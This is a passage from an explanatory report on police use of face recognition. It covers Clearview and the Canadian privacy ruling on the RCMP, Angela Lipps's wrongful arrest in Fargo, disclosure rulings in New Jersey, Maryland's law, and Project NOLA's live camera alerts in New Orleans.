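These decisions all concern the seller, but Canada's privacy commissioner also ruled on a customer. In February 2021, the federal commissioner and three provincial ones found that Clearview had unlawfully collected images of Canadians' faces. In June 2021, the federal commissioner, Daniel Therrien, reported on the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, which had paid for Clearview's product.

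Canada's Privacy Act allows a federal institution to collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of its programs or activities. Therrien reasoned that an activity is not legitimate under the act if it depends on information that a supplier gathered unlawfully. He concluded that the police had broken the law by collecting Clearview's results. The force objected that the act did not require it to check how a private supplier got its data, and that such a requirement would be unreasonable. Therrien answered that without this requirement, a government could buy from a company information that it may not collect itself.

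The police force at first denied using Clearview, then said it had used the software mainly to identify child victims of sexual abuse. Therrien's office found that about 6 percent of the searches were for that purpose and that the force could not account for about 85 percent.

Therrien's finding matters because a police force is much easier to hold to account than a foreign vendor, which can ignore a fine from a country where it has no office. The finding also makes the people who decide whether to buy a tool responsible for asking, before the purchase, where its data came from. Sweden's regulator had acted on a similar principle in February 2021, when it fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview without authority. Therrien could not impose a fine. The Canadian police disputed his reading of the law but agreed to follow his recommendations, and he asked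 Parliament to write the duty into the act. American law has no general rule of this kind.

### Who pays for it now

In the United States, Clearview has kept its police customers and gained larger federal ones. In September 2025, 404 Media reported a $3.75 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement for cases of child exploitation and assaults on officers. In February 2026, *Wired* reported that Customs and Border Protection would pay $225,000 to give intelligence staff a year of access.

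West Fargo's small police department paid Clearview far less, $1,000 in 2020, according to *West Fargo Police Department*, an entry in the Atlas of Surveillance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's database of police technology. West Fargo's police chief, Pete Nielsen, said in March 2026 that the department had used Clearview's software since 2020 and allowed only two trained officers to run it, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*.

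### How Lipps became a suspect

In late April and early May 2025, bank cameras in the Fargo area recorded a woman using a false identity card to take money. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later described an organized operation that trained people, almost all of them women, to draw on other people's home equity credit lines. According to KFGO (2026), they often kept each sum below $10,000 to avoid federal reporting.

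West Fargo police had a similar case. One of their investigators used the photograph on the fake identity card as the probe image, rather than a frame from the bank's video. A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) names Clearview as the software. Clearview returned a picture of Lipps from social media, according to her legal complaint, which ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes.

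Searching the card's photo was a reasonable way to look for a lead, since people often put their own photo on a fake card to satisfy a bank teller. But such a search can show, at most, whose face is on the card. If the thieves had copied a picture of Lipps from the internet, Clearview may have correctly matched the photo to her even though she had nothing to do with the crime. In that case, a better algorithm or a stricter threshold would not have helped her. A detective could have tested the lead by comparing the woman in the bank's video with the card's photo, and then with Lipps.

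West Fargo's detectives decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Their department told MPR News that it had passed Lipps's name to Fargo at Fargo's request (*Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*). Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had also sent the surveillance photos to the North Dakota State and Local Intelligence Center, the state office that normally handled such searches for Fargo, but nobody had.

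The Fargo police later published a timeline, which Coen (2026) reproduces in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Fargo police send the case to the State's Attorney, the county prosecutor |
| July 1 | The prosecutor files charges; a judge issues a warrant and authorizes extradition |
| July 14 | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
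| October 30 | She arrives at the Cass County Jail in Fargo |
| December 5 | The prosecutor tells a Fargo detective that she is in custody |
| December 12 | Her lawyer tells the prosecutor of evidence that may clear her |
| December 19 | A detective interviews her for the first time |
| December 23 | The detective and the prosecutor agree to drop the charges |

She left the jail the next day, Christmas Eve. US marshals had arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). For part of that time, her complaint acknowledges, Tennessee was first dealing with alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offenses. In Fargo, the court set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay, and she stayed in jail another 55 days.

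By the department's account, Fargo police did not know for 36 of those days that the woman they had charged was in the local jail. The case against her collapsed less than two weeks after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The police could have sought the same records before asking for a warrant.

Lipps lost her home, her car and her dog while she was in custody. She says the jail released her in the North Dakota winter with no coat and no way home. Zibolski disputed this in Prairie Public's *Zibolski*, saying that a detective had offered her a hotel room and help with a ride, which she declined, and that the jail gives winter clothing to anyone who asks.

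### What the police skipped

Zibolski first responded in March 2026 by defending the investigation, pointing out that a prosecutor had reviewed it and a judge had found probable cause. His argument is weaker because neither had seen the evidence themselves. Like the reviewers in Porcha Woodruff's case in Detroit, they relied on what a detective had written.

According to TechSpot's account of the complaint, Lipps alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, did not disclose in his warrant request that the match came from the photo on a fake card or that such a match is only a lead. If so, neither the prosecutor nor the judge had any way to discover the mistake. The complaint also says that West Fargo police considered the match insufficient on its own to support charges.

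Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers, who knew she lived in Tennessee, checked whether she had traveled to North Dakota. The complaint also lists differences in build, facial features and tattoos between Lipps and the woman on the video. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who represented Robert Williams, told A&E Crime + Investigation that police had the thief's fingerprints and DNA and could have sought a warrant for the location history of Lipps's phone.

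One of Lipps's lawyers, Eric Rice, faults Fargo for not showing her photo to witnesses in a lineup. A lineup would have been a weak safeguard because, as Detroit's cases showed, a witness may well pick a lookalike that software has found. The travel, bank and phone records were better tests because they did not depend on her appearance.

Using another department's access to Clearview made each of these omissions easier. Nielsen maintains that West Fargo supplied a possible suspect and that a department receiving such information must decide for itself whether it supports charges. Clearview takes a similar view of its customers, telling A&E that its software generates leads and does not make identifications. The officers who understood the search were not investigating Lipps, while the Fargo detectives on her case did not know what had been searched and believed that a state office had examined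 the surveillance photos.

When the story became public in March 2026, well after her release, the department initially said its detectives had used the state center's tool. Zibolski learned on March 19, eight months after the arrest, that this was wrong. He immediately sent the surveillance photos to the state center, and told reporters that the new searches had brought other people to the department's attention.

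### Fargo's apology and its new policy

On March 24 Zibolski, who had already announced his retirement and was in his last week, apologized for the effect on public trust. He did not apologize to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He said there might be no discipline, since he had found no malicious or intentional conduct and thought the cause might be "a lack of knowledge."

His temporary order restricted face recognition to criminal investigators, required a commander's approval and banned the use of other departments' software, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review*. KFGO reported that he also began working with the county sheriff to have the jail formally notify police whenever it books someone on a Fargo warrant. Such a notice would have taken little effort and might have shortened Lipps's detention by weeks.

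A permanent policy followed a day later. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) is copyrighted by Lexipol, a company that sells ready-made policy manuals to police, and includes local details such as the name of the state center. Officers may search for unknown suspects only in felonies and serious misdemeanors, after other ways of identifying them have failed. A supervisor must review the case before the search. The result is only a lead, and the officer must record how many leads the search produced and what other evidence supports the identification. Before the case goes to a prosecutor, the supervisor must check that independent evidence supports it.

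That last check directly addresses the main failure. The ban on other departments' software also means each search should leave a request with a case number at the state center. But the policy does not require officers to tell a judge, in a warrant request, that software produced the name, and it has no rule about photos taken from identity documents. Under the policy, officers "should" submit every available image of an incident, which would have sent the surveillance photos to the state, although the stated purpose is partly to find a broader pool of suspects. The policy also permits searches for any other legitimate police purpose that the department's coordinator approves.

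The audit rule is also weak. The coordinator is responsible for periodic audits, which "should" but don't have to include a monthly review of searches and case outcomes, and the department doesn't have to publish the audits. Fargo's chief can rewrite this policy at any time, whereas Detroit's rules come from a settlement that a federal court can enforce until 2028.

### Charges that could return

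The prosecutor dismissed the charges against Lipps without prejudice, so the state can file them again. In a statement to A&E, Zibolski's interim successor, Travis Stefonowicz, acknowledged that the original investigation "could have been more complete" and said the charges might return if further investigation supported them. Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that Lipps's lawyers had asked for a statement that she took no part in the frauds and had not received one.

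The police have one legitimate reason for caution, because a large fraud inquiry is still under way, with a suspect from New Jersey in custody. It is harder to see why that inquiry prevents them from clearing Lipps. They have bank records that place her in another state, and the only publicly known evidence linking her to the case is a search that the chief admitted was mishandled.

On September 15, 2026, Lipps sued the city and Heck in federal court for $10 million, with claims including false arrest and malicious prosecution. Heck is not accused of running the search. The city's lawyers have denied all of Lipps's allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). A dismissal with prejudice would bar Lipps from suing again over the arrest, but prosecutors could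 still charge her.

### Who is liable

Heck, the detective, can claim qualified immunity, a defense the city does not have. But a city is not automatically liable for what its officers do. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Monell* (1978), a plaintiff must show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. Lipps therefore alleges that Fargo had no policy, training or supervision for face recognition when Heck asked for the warrant.

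Zibolski's explanation for the errors therefore helps the detective, because not knowing enough about face recognition suggests carelessness rather than the deliberate or reckless omission that Woodruff had to show. It may hurt the city, because it also suggests that the city had not trained him. Federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove earlier fault, so Fargo's new policy will be of limited use to the woman arrested in this case.

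Few courts have ruled on these questions, partly because defendants settle. The case of Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia who had never been to Louisiana, could have become a test case. Police near Atlanta arrested him the day after Thanksgiving in 2022 on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, outside New Orleans, for the theft of designer purses. He spent six days in jail. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* traces the warrant to a single Clearview match, which the sheriff's office obtained under a $25,000 contract it signed in 2019.

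The detective attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention software. A detective in Baton Rouge then relied on that identification to get a second warrant for Reid for a different theft. The sheriff's office had also used the same phrase to obtain warrants from the same judge for two other people over the Jefferson Parish theft, and later withdrew them. Phone records showed that Reid had been in Georgia. In May 2025 he accepted $200,000 from the sheriff's office, which admitted no fault.

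Settlements like Reid's pay the person who was harmed but create no precedent, so the next detective can still argue that no earlier case had made the law clear, as Judge Levy suggested in Woodruff's case. Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit in Kentucky may begin to change that. Police in Florence arrested him in 2024, accusing him of trying to cash a fraudulent check, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he was not at the bank. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

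Judge Meredith rejected that argument for now. According to ID Tech, he ruled that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest and saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have got the warrant had he fully explained how he identified Osorio. A model police policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), which cites a state statute, also tells officers that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. But that version appeared after Osorio's arrest, and breaking a department's policy does not in itself violate the Constitution.

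Kilmer may raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence, because at this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. A trial judge's decision also binds no other court, and it rarely counts as the kind of precedent that makes the law clear for the next officer. But an official who is denied immunity can usually appeal immediately. An appeal by Kilmer would go to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. A ruling against him there could prevent detectives in all four states from arguing that the law was unclear.

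North Dakota is in a different circuit, so Lipps could cite Meredith only as persuasive authority. Meredith fits her case better than it fits Woodruff's, since no witness is known to have identified Lipps. Much will depend on what else Heck put in his warrant request.

### At least fifteen wrongful arrests

Wessler told A&E that he knew of 14 wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition. According to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)*, the ACLU counts the arrest of Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, as at least the fifteenth. In 2023, Fortune found at least five Black plaintiffs who had sued over such arrests.

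Dillon's arrest resembles Lipps's in that one agency ran the search and another built the case. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* reports that an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search on grainy pictures of a man accused of trying to lure a child at a restaurant, and that police in Jacksonville Beach then got the warrant. A restaurant employee had also picked Dillon from a photo lineup. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer knew of a license plate reader search indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the area around the time of the incident, but left it out of the warrant application.

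Jacksonville's sheriff was also involved in the arrest of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail over a car stolen 400 miles from where he was working, according to Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'*.

Fifteen is a minimum because most people have no way to find out that software picked them. Officers often leave the face search out of the documents that defense lawyers and judges see. In Cleveland, a detective investigating a murder told a judge that police had "received an identification" of a suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert, from a "Fusion center," an office that shares intelligence among agencies. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers of a brief it joined in support of Tolbert, says the identification came from a face search that had returned several people, and that someone had warned the detective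 it was only a lead. Clearview prints a similar disclaimer with its results, the ACLU of Ohio notes. The trial judge threw out the evidence from the search of Tolbert's home, and prosecutors appealed. Tolbert has not been cleared, so he is not among the fifteen, but his lawyers might easily never have learned of the face search.

Some searches never pass through a police computer, so a department that counts only its own searches will miss them. In March 2020, a SunTrust Bank investigator identified Kimberlee Williams as a fraud suspect after an alert on CrimeDex, a network where investigators share information, suggested her based on face recognition. The ACLU (2026) set out the evidence in a letter. In Reno, a casino's face recognition system led to the arrest of Jason Killinger. The officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a match required corroboration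 and he had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

As in Detroit, the total also leaves out anyone who pleaded guilty and people who lack the money or records to prove where they were. Reid had phone records that placed him in Georgia and a lawyer who contacted the sheriff's office, while Lipps had a public defender and ordinary bank transactions.

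Nobody can calculate an error rate from the fifteen arrests. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with his product, but most searches never lead to an arrest, and nobody knows how many did or how many of those arrested were innocent. To calculate one, police would have to record each search, each arrest that followed and how the case ended. Fargo's policy now asks for most of that information every month.

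## New Jersey and Maryland: telling defendants that software picked them out

Some people wrongly arrested after face searches learned about the software only because an officer mentioned in passing that "the computer" had found them, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024). Other defendants may never find out. Police treat the result as a lead, so a detective puts the person in a photo lineup, a witness picks the photo, and the charging papers cite the witness, while the search may appear only in an internal log.

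Contracts give officers another reason not to disclose the software. Clearview's agreements with several departments bar police from using its results as evidence in court or in any court filing. An officer who takes that literally might leave the software out of a warrant request, where a judge most needs to know about it.

### What police leave out of their reports

The Post requested records from more than 100 departments that had publicly acknowledged using face recognition. Thirty sent incident reports and warrants covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The reporters checked court records for mentions of the software and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached did not know police had used it.

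In some reports, police wrote only that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means." Police in Evansville, Indiana, wrote that they had recognized a man by his tattooed arms, long hair and old booking photos. In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result came with the message "Please do not document this investigative lead." A deputy chief there said that state law exempts investigative techniques from public disclosure. The department would name the source if someone asked in a criminal proceeding, the deputy chief said, but a defendant who does not know about the search has no reason to ask.

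The best figures come from Miami, where police logged 2,500 searches over four years. Cases involving those searches led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about a dozen of the people arrested, or one in 16, learned that police had used the software. The true share may be higher, because the Post could not reach everyone and Miami police said they had run some of the searches to find known suspects' social media accounts.

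Katherine Fernandez Rundle, the state attorney in Miami, said that in the vast majority of cases police had not told her office about the software either. After the Post's inquiries, she and the police promised clearer disclosure, but her office would not commit to reviewing the 186 arrests.

The 30 departments are not a random sample. They released case records when most others did not, so there is little reason to expect the rest to be more candid.

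### Francisco Arteaga's request

On the day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a man pistol-whipped an employee of a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and escaped with $8,950. *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga*, a 2023 decision by the New Jersey Appellate Division, describes the investigation. Detectives sent a still from the security video to a state intelligence center, where an investigator found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York City police. A detective there chose a new still, searched with it, and offered Arteaga as a "possible match."

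The New Jersey detectives put Arteaga's photo in two lineups, each with five fillers, and both the injured employee and the store manager picked him. The manager had not seen the robbery, but she believed she had spoken to the robber on an earlier visit, and she had watched the video two or three times. Arteaga said he had been with relatives in New York State that day and had never been to New Jersey.

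His lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's name, version, source code and error rates, the original probe image and every edited copy, the candidate list with its scores, the size and sources of the gallery, and the analyst's report and qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photo and the candidate list, along with some handwritten notes. The trial judge refused to order the rest. She reasoned that the New York police were outside the prosecutor's control, and that the grounds for arrest came from the witnesses rather than the software, which had only supplied a photo.

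Both points depend on *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to give the defense favorable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. The duty covers evidence that would weaken a prosecution witness's credibility. It also covers evidence known to police and others working on the case, even if the prosecutor is unaware of it.

In June 2023 the appeals court reversed the judge and ordered prosecutors to produce the other 11 items. It counted the New York police as part of the prosecution team because they had run the search at New Jersey's request and had already supplied some of the records. It also rejected the idea that the witnesses' identifications made the search irrelevant. If the software picked the wrong man, the lineup had no photo of the robber for the witnesses to choose. The other candidates might also include the real robber.

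Prosecutors objected that nobody knew whether the missing records would help Arteaga, and the court answered that nobody could find out until the defense had seen them. A Florida appeals court had taken the opposite approach in *Lynch v. State* (2018). It rejected Willie Lynch's complaint that he never received the other candidates' photos, because he could not show that any of them resembled him, which he could hardly have done without seeing them. The courts differed partly because Lynch had already been convicted and had to show that the photos would probably have changed the verdict, while Arteaga was still preparing for trial in a state with unusually broad disclosure rules.

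The court still let prosecutors use both witnesses against Arteaga, holding that the reason police put someone in a lineup does not affect whether the lineup itself was fair. A New Jersey defendant may tell the jury that software picked him because he resembled the culprit, but that fact alone will not keep the identification out of the trial.

### What the ruling did for him

The New York police declined to provide the information, and New Jersey prosecutors said they could not obtain it. The prosecutors reduced the charges. Arteaga, who had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery and went home in November 2023. He maintains that he is innocent, and told New Jersey Monitor (*A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use*, 2024) that he gave up the fight for his children's sake.

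The New Jersey court could not compel a police force in another state, but it could have penalized New Jersey's prosecutors, for example by excluding the identifications. The plea ended the case before any judge had to decide whether to do so. Arteaga recalled a fellow prisoner hugging him in a courthouse holding cell because the ruling was sending the man home, so it helped at least one other defendant. But Tamar Lerer, the public defender who argued the appeal, said in 2024 that prosecutors were still telling defense lawyers to subpoena the records themselves, although the ruling had made obtaining them the state's job.

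### The New Jersey Supreme Court narrows the list

Three years later the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the same 13 items in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021, an informant who had not seen it watched video recorded two blocks away. He knew one man in the video as "Fat Daddy" and gave police an Instagram username. Police ran the account's profile picture through a regional face recognition system. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, while another returned pictures of him in the top five places. The informant then identified a mug shot of Miles as Fat Daddy. Other people recognized Miles in video from before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the shooter.

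The trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce everything on Arteaga's list. They handed over four pages of results and a letter in which the state police said they had no record of any request.

In June 2026 the justices unanimously rejected "a mechanical application" of Arteaga's list to every case. Prosecutors must still identify the software, its version, its operator and the database, and show how police used them, including the probe image, any edits and the matches. The court said this basic information is, in most cases, "the minimum necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial." But if the state shows good reason to protect source code or other trade secrets, the defendant must show a particular need for them. Miles's lawyer had told the justices he was not sure the source code would help.

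This compromise should do most defendants little harm. A poor still image, a loose threshold or a careless reviewer can produce a false match even when the code is sound, and the basic records can reveal all three. A defendant may have more trouble getting error rates that a vendor has never published. The court also left the trial judge to decide what happens if prosecutors again fail to produce the records, a question Arteaga's plea left open.

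The decision binds only New Jersey. Courts elsewhere disagree about whether *Brady* covers face searches, according to the Post. In 2024, a Minnesota judge excluded a face recognition result because the software did not "consistently produce accurate results."

### The case for saying less

Prosecutors in the Miles case argued that face recognition was only an investigative tool, that they would not mention it at trial, and that the informant's tip would have led police to Miles anyway. The state's police chiefs added that courts should rarely order the release of source code and other proprietary information. A spokeswoman for Pflugerville, Texas, told the Post that the city's detectives do not normally list in a report every database they use. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that Nicholas Picerno, a police captain in Montgomery County, Maryland,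 said his department does not treat face recognition as forensic science like DNA or fingerprints.

The argument is reasonable for source code but weak for the search itself. It assumes that the later evidence is independent of the software, and the defense cannot test that assumption without knowing about the search. As Detroit's lineups showed, a witness who picks a lookalike has not confirmed the match independently. Calling the result a lead does not make it harmless either. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the court that if the man in the profile picture had never been arrested in New York or New Jersey, the system was bound to miss him.

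New Jersey's attorney general opposed disclosing how the software works but conceded most of this point, telling the court it was prudent to disclose which image police had searched with and which matches came back. The office's lawyers argued that these records are more likely to matter in a particular case and much less burdensome to produce.

### Maryland writes the duty into law

Maryland's rules, set out in the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), took effect on October 1, 2024. Police may use face recognition to investigate violent crimes, human trafficking, child abuse, child pornography, hate crimes, stalking, fentanyl importation, aggravated animal cruelty and certain weapons offenses. They may also use it to help find fugitives wanted for similar crimes in other states. Shoplifting and bank fraud, the crimes that led to the arrests of Robert Williams and Angela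 Lipps, are not on the list. But the act allows searches for any crime involving "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security," and no outside official has to agree that a case qualifies.

The act bans live face recognition in criminal investigations and searches based on sketches. Police may normally search only driver's license photos and mug shots. They may use another gallery if they have a contract that governs how its owner collects images and ends if the owner seriously breaks those terms. The act does not ban Clearview by name, but it requires police to address how a vendor collects its pictures, much as Canada's privacy commissioner thought a police force should.

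Under Maryland's act, a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. Police need "additional, independently obtained evidence," but the act does not say whether a witness's choice from a lineup counts. It only forbids officers to tell the witness beforehand that software found the suspect. The ACLU of Maryland had asked officials to close this gap, as Detroit's settlement did.

Prosecutors may not introduce a match at trial, but they may cite one at a preliminary hearing or in a warrant application. The act mentions warrants nowhere else, and it does not require police to get a warrant before running a search. ID Tech also describes Maryland's law as having no warrant requirement.

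Maryland prosecutors must tell the defense that police used face recognition, even if the prosecution does not rely on it. This requirement is narrower than New Jersey's rules.

| Record | Arteaga (2023) | Miles (2026) | Maryland's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Name and version | Name and version | Name |
| Error rates | Yes | Published figures, at least | Not mentioned |
| Probe image and edits | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
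| Candidates | Up to 20, with scores | Matches | Results that led to further investigation |
| Gallery | Size, sources and upkeep | Basic information | Name and description |
| Analyst | Report and qualifications | Report and qualifications | Not mentioned |
| Source code | Yes | Only if the defense shows a particular need | Not mentioned |

Maryland defendants can still seek the missing records under *Brady* and the ordinary discovery rules. But the act, on its most natural reading, does not entitle them to information about the candidates police ignored, who may include the real culprit. With some exceptions, the act bars evidence from searches that break its limits on crimes, galleries and methods. That penalty does not apply when police fail to disclose, because the disclosure requirement is in a separate section.

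Only someone with state-approved training may verify a match, and officers who use the software must repeat the training every year. The legislature gave the corrections department until June 30, 2026, 21 months after the act took effect, to create the course, and did not say who could verify matches in the meantime.

Each department must audit its own compliance by October 1 every year. It does not have to publish the audit, but it must show the results to prosecutors, the public defender or the attorney general on request. By February 1 it must publish a report that gives the number of searches, the types of crime, the matches that led to further investigation, and the age, race and sex of the people involved. The report does not have to say how many people police arrested or how their cases ended, so Maryland still won't have the figures to calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful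 arrest. Anyone may sue a department to make it comply, but the act does not provide for damages.

### How many states have rules

Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted 15 states that limited police use at the end of 2024, including New Jersey, whose rule came from the Arteaga ruling. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* gave the same number in 2026. Neither count includes Indiana, whose law on lineups took effect in 2026, so the total is now at least 16. The Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, counted only 13 states, plus 23 cities and counties, in its December 2025 *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology*.

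Laperruque's chart, which does not cover annual reports, supplies all but the last row of this table.

| Rule | States |
|---|---|
| Notice to defendants | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| Warrant, court order or probable cause | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Serious crimes only | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
| Accuracy testing | Colorado, Virginia |
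| No arrest on a match alone | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
| Public annual report | At least Maryland and Virginia |

Laperruque wants warrants to be the basis of these laws. He argues that they would rarely slow down a real investigation, since a picture of someone committing a crime already gives police probable cause to identify that person. For the same reason, a warrant requirement would have done little for Porcha Woodruff. Warrants protect people whom police have no good reason to identify, such as protesters, but they do not ensure that the software found the right face. New Hampshire's House rejected a warrant bill in March 2026, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1283 (2026)* (2026).

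If police comply, notice helps a person wrongly picked out by the software more than limits on searching do. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use of face recognition since the state's notice law passed in 2022. Limits on searching are easier to get around, because a department can ask another one to search for it. Officers in Austin and San Francisco, which had both banned police use of face recognition, got neighboring agencies to run searches for them. Austin rewrote its policy to forbid this after the Post reported it.

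## New Orleans: live face recognition run by a private camera network

For about two years, cameras run by Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, compared the faces of people on New Orleans streets with a watch list and sent alerts to police officers' phones. But a city ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only for individual searches, with checks and reports.

No other major American city is known to have used live face recognition this widely. Tampa's police tried it in 2001, but their logs showed that it had identified no one in the police database, according to *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026).

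### What the council had allowed

The New Orleans City Council banned police use of face recognition in 2020. In July 2022, with killings at levels last seen in the mid-2000s, it lifted the ban for 39 listed crimes, Insurance Journal reported. Two weeks later it added conditions. The sponsors had wanted to require a judge's approval for each search, but the council dropped that requirement after the criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

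The remaining procedure was still demanding. Under the New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), an officer with a picture of an unknown person fills in a form that counts as a sworn statement. The officer names the crime and, except in an emergency, certifies that other reasonable ways of identifying the person have failed. A supervisor must approve the form, and the department's intelligence unit checks it. The picture then goes to a state-run intelligence center in Baton Rouge, which reports a match only if two trained examiners agree. The department logs each request and its outcome, and the council receives figures every quarter. The rules forbid police to use face recognition "as a surveillance tool."

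Police rarely used this route. In nine months they submitted 15 requests, 14 for Black men and one for a Black woman, and none led to an arrest, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). By May 2025 the searches had helped in only one case that led to an arrest. Investigators complained that the process was slow and often found nobody.

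### How the alerts worked

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. Residents, churches, bars and other businesses host its cameras and pay a fee. The network has about 5,000 cameras, which feed a control room on the University of New Orleans campus. About 200 of them, mostly in and around the French Quarter, can recognize faces. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) dates the face recognition cameras to early 2023, when Lagarde spent an $87,000 bequest on cameras that can detect a person about 700 feet away. Lagarde says they began in 2022.

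Lagarde decides who goes on the watch list. He adds people the authorities have publicly named as wanted for felonies, and others he believes are involved in serious crime. When a camera matched a passing face, an app on officers' phones showed the person's name and location. Officers quickly looked the person up, went to the location and tried to make an arrest. Officers could not search the system themselves or change the list. Project NOLA's staff could also enter a name or a picture and retrieve every clip of that person from the past 30 days.

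The size of the list has a large effect on the number of false alerts. In December 2025 it held about 250 people, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), but Project NOLA had said in 2023 that its database included more than 30,000 "suspected and known criminals." Suppose that the cameras check 10,000 faces a day and that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The expected number of false matches a day is then

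10,000 × 250 × 0.000001 = 2.5 with the short list, and

10,000 × 30,000 × 0.000001 = 300 with the full database.

The number of faces and the error rate are assumptions. Project NOLA has not published its threshold or error rate, and Lagarde describes the software only as a proprietary "mashup of multiple algorithms." Pictures taken at night or from hundreds of feet away could make the real error rate much higher.

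### How the arrangement fell outside the ordinance

Nearly every step of the lawful procedure was missing from the alerts.

| Step | What the city required | What happened with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a search | A sworn request about one picture, approved by a supervisor | The cameras checked every face, with no request |
| Type of crime | Listed serious crimes | Lagarde chose whom to list; at least four people arrested faced only nonviolent charges |
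| Checking the match | Two trained state examiners | Project NOLA's staff and the officers who responded |
| Keeping records | A police log of every request, open to audit | The city did not track the alerts |
| Reporting | Quarterly figures to the council | None of the arrests appeared in the reports |

The Post's reporters identified the arrests from police reports, court records and Project NOLA's Facebook posts. According to the posts, the face recognition cameras played a part in at least 34 arrests. Nobody can verify that number, because neither the city nor Project NOLA publishes a full list of cases. It is also impossible to tell whether police arrested the wrong person in any case. In most of the arrests for which police released detailed records, officers did not mention the face match.

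The city paid Project NOLA nothing, so the council had no contract to review. A purchase might also have led someone to ask who made the equipment. Several cameras looked nearly identical to models made by Dahua, the Chinese company that made the app some officers had installed. Since 2020, federal law has barred agencies from spending federal money on Dahua products, and the New Orleans police receive tens of millions of federal dollars. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick said she had not known who made the app or the cameras.

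### Is an alert just a tip?

The city's defenders argue that police never used face recognition. District Attorney Jason Williams compared Lagarde's alerts to a call from a resident who sees a crime from her window. Police may act on such a call without a contract with the caller or a report to the council.

Officers had installed an app and logged in to receive these alerts, which is closer to subscribing to a service than to getting an unsolicited call. They also asked Lagarde for help. In 2024, a detective looking for a man who had snatched a phone sent him stills from a city camera. Lagarde used clothing recognition to find better footage of the man, ran face recognition on it and gave the detective a possible name. The detective found matching photos on social media and got a warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French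 Quarter. He pleaded guilty to theft.

The police report said that Lagarde had helped to identify the man, but it left out the face recognition and the alert. A police official, David Barnes, told the Post that the detective had asked only for video and that Lagarde sometimes overstates his part in arrests. The department's rules require officers to send all requests for "use of or access to" face recognition software through its intelligence unit. According to the Post, the detective asked an outsider to identify a suspect and the outsider used face recognition to do it, which is much harder to call a tip than an unprompted alert.

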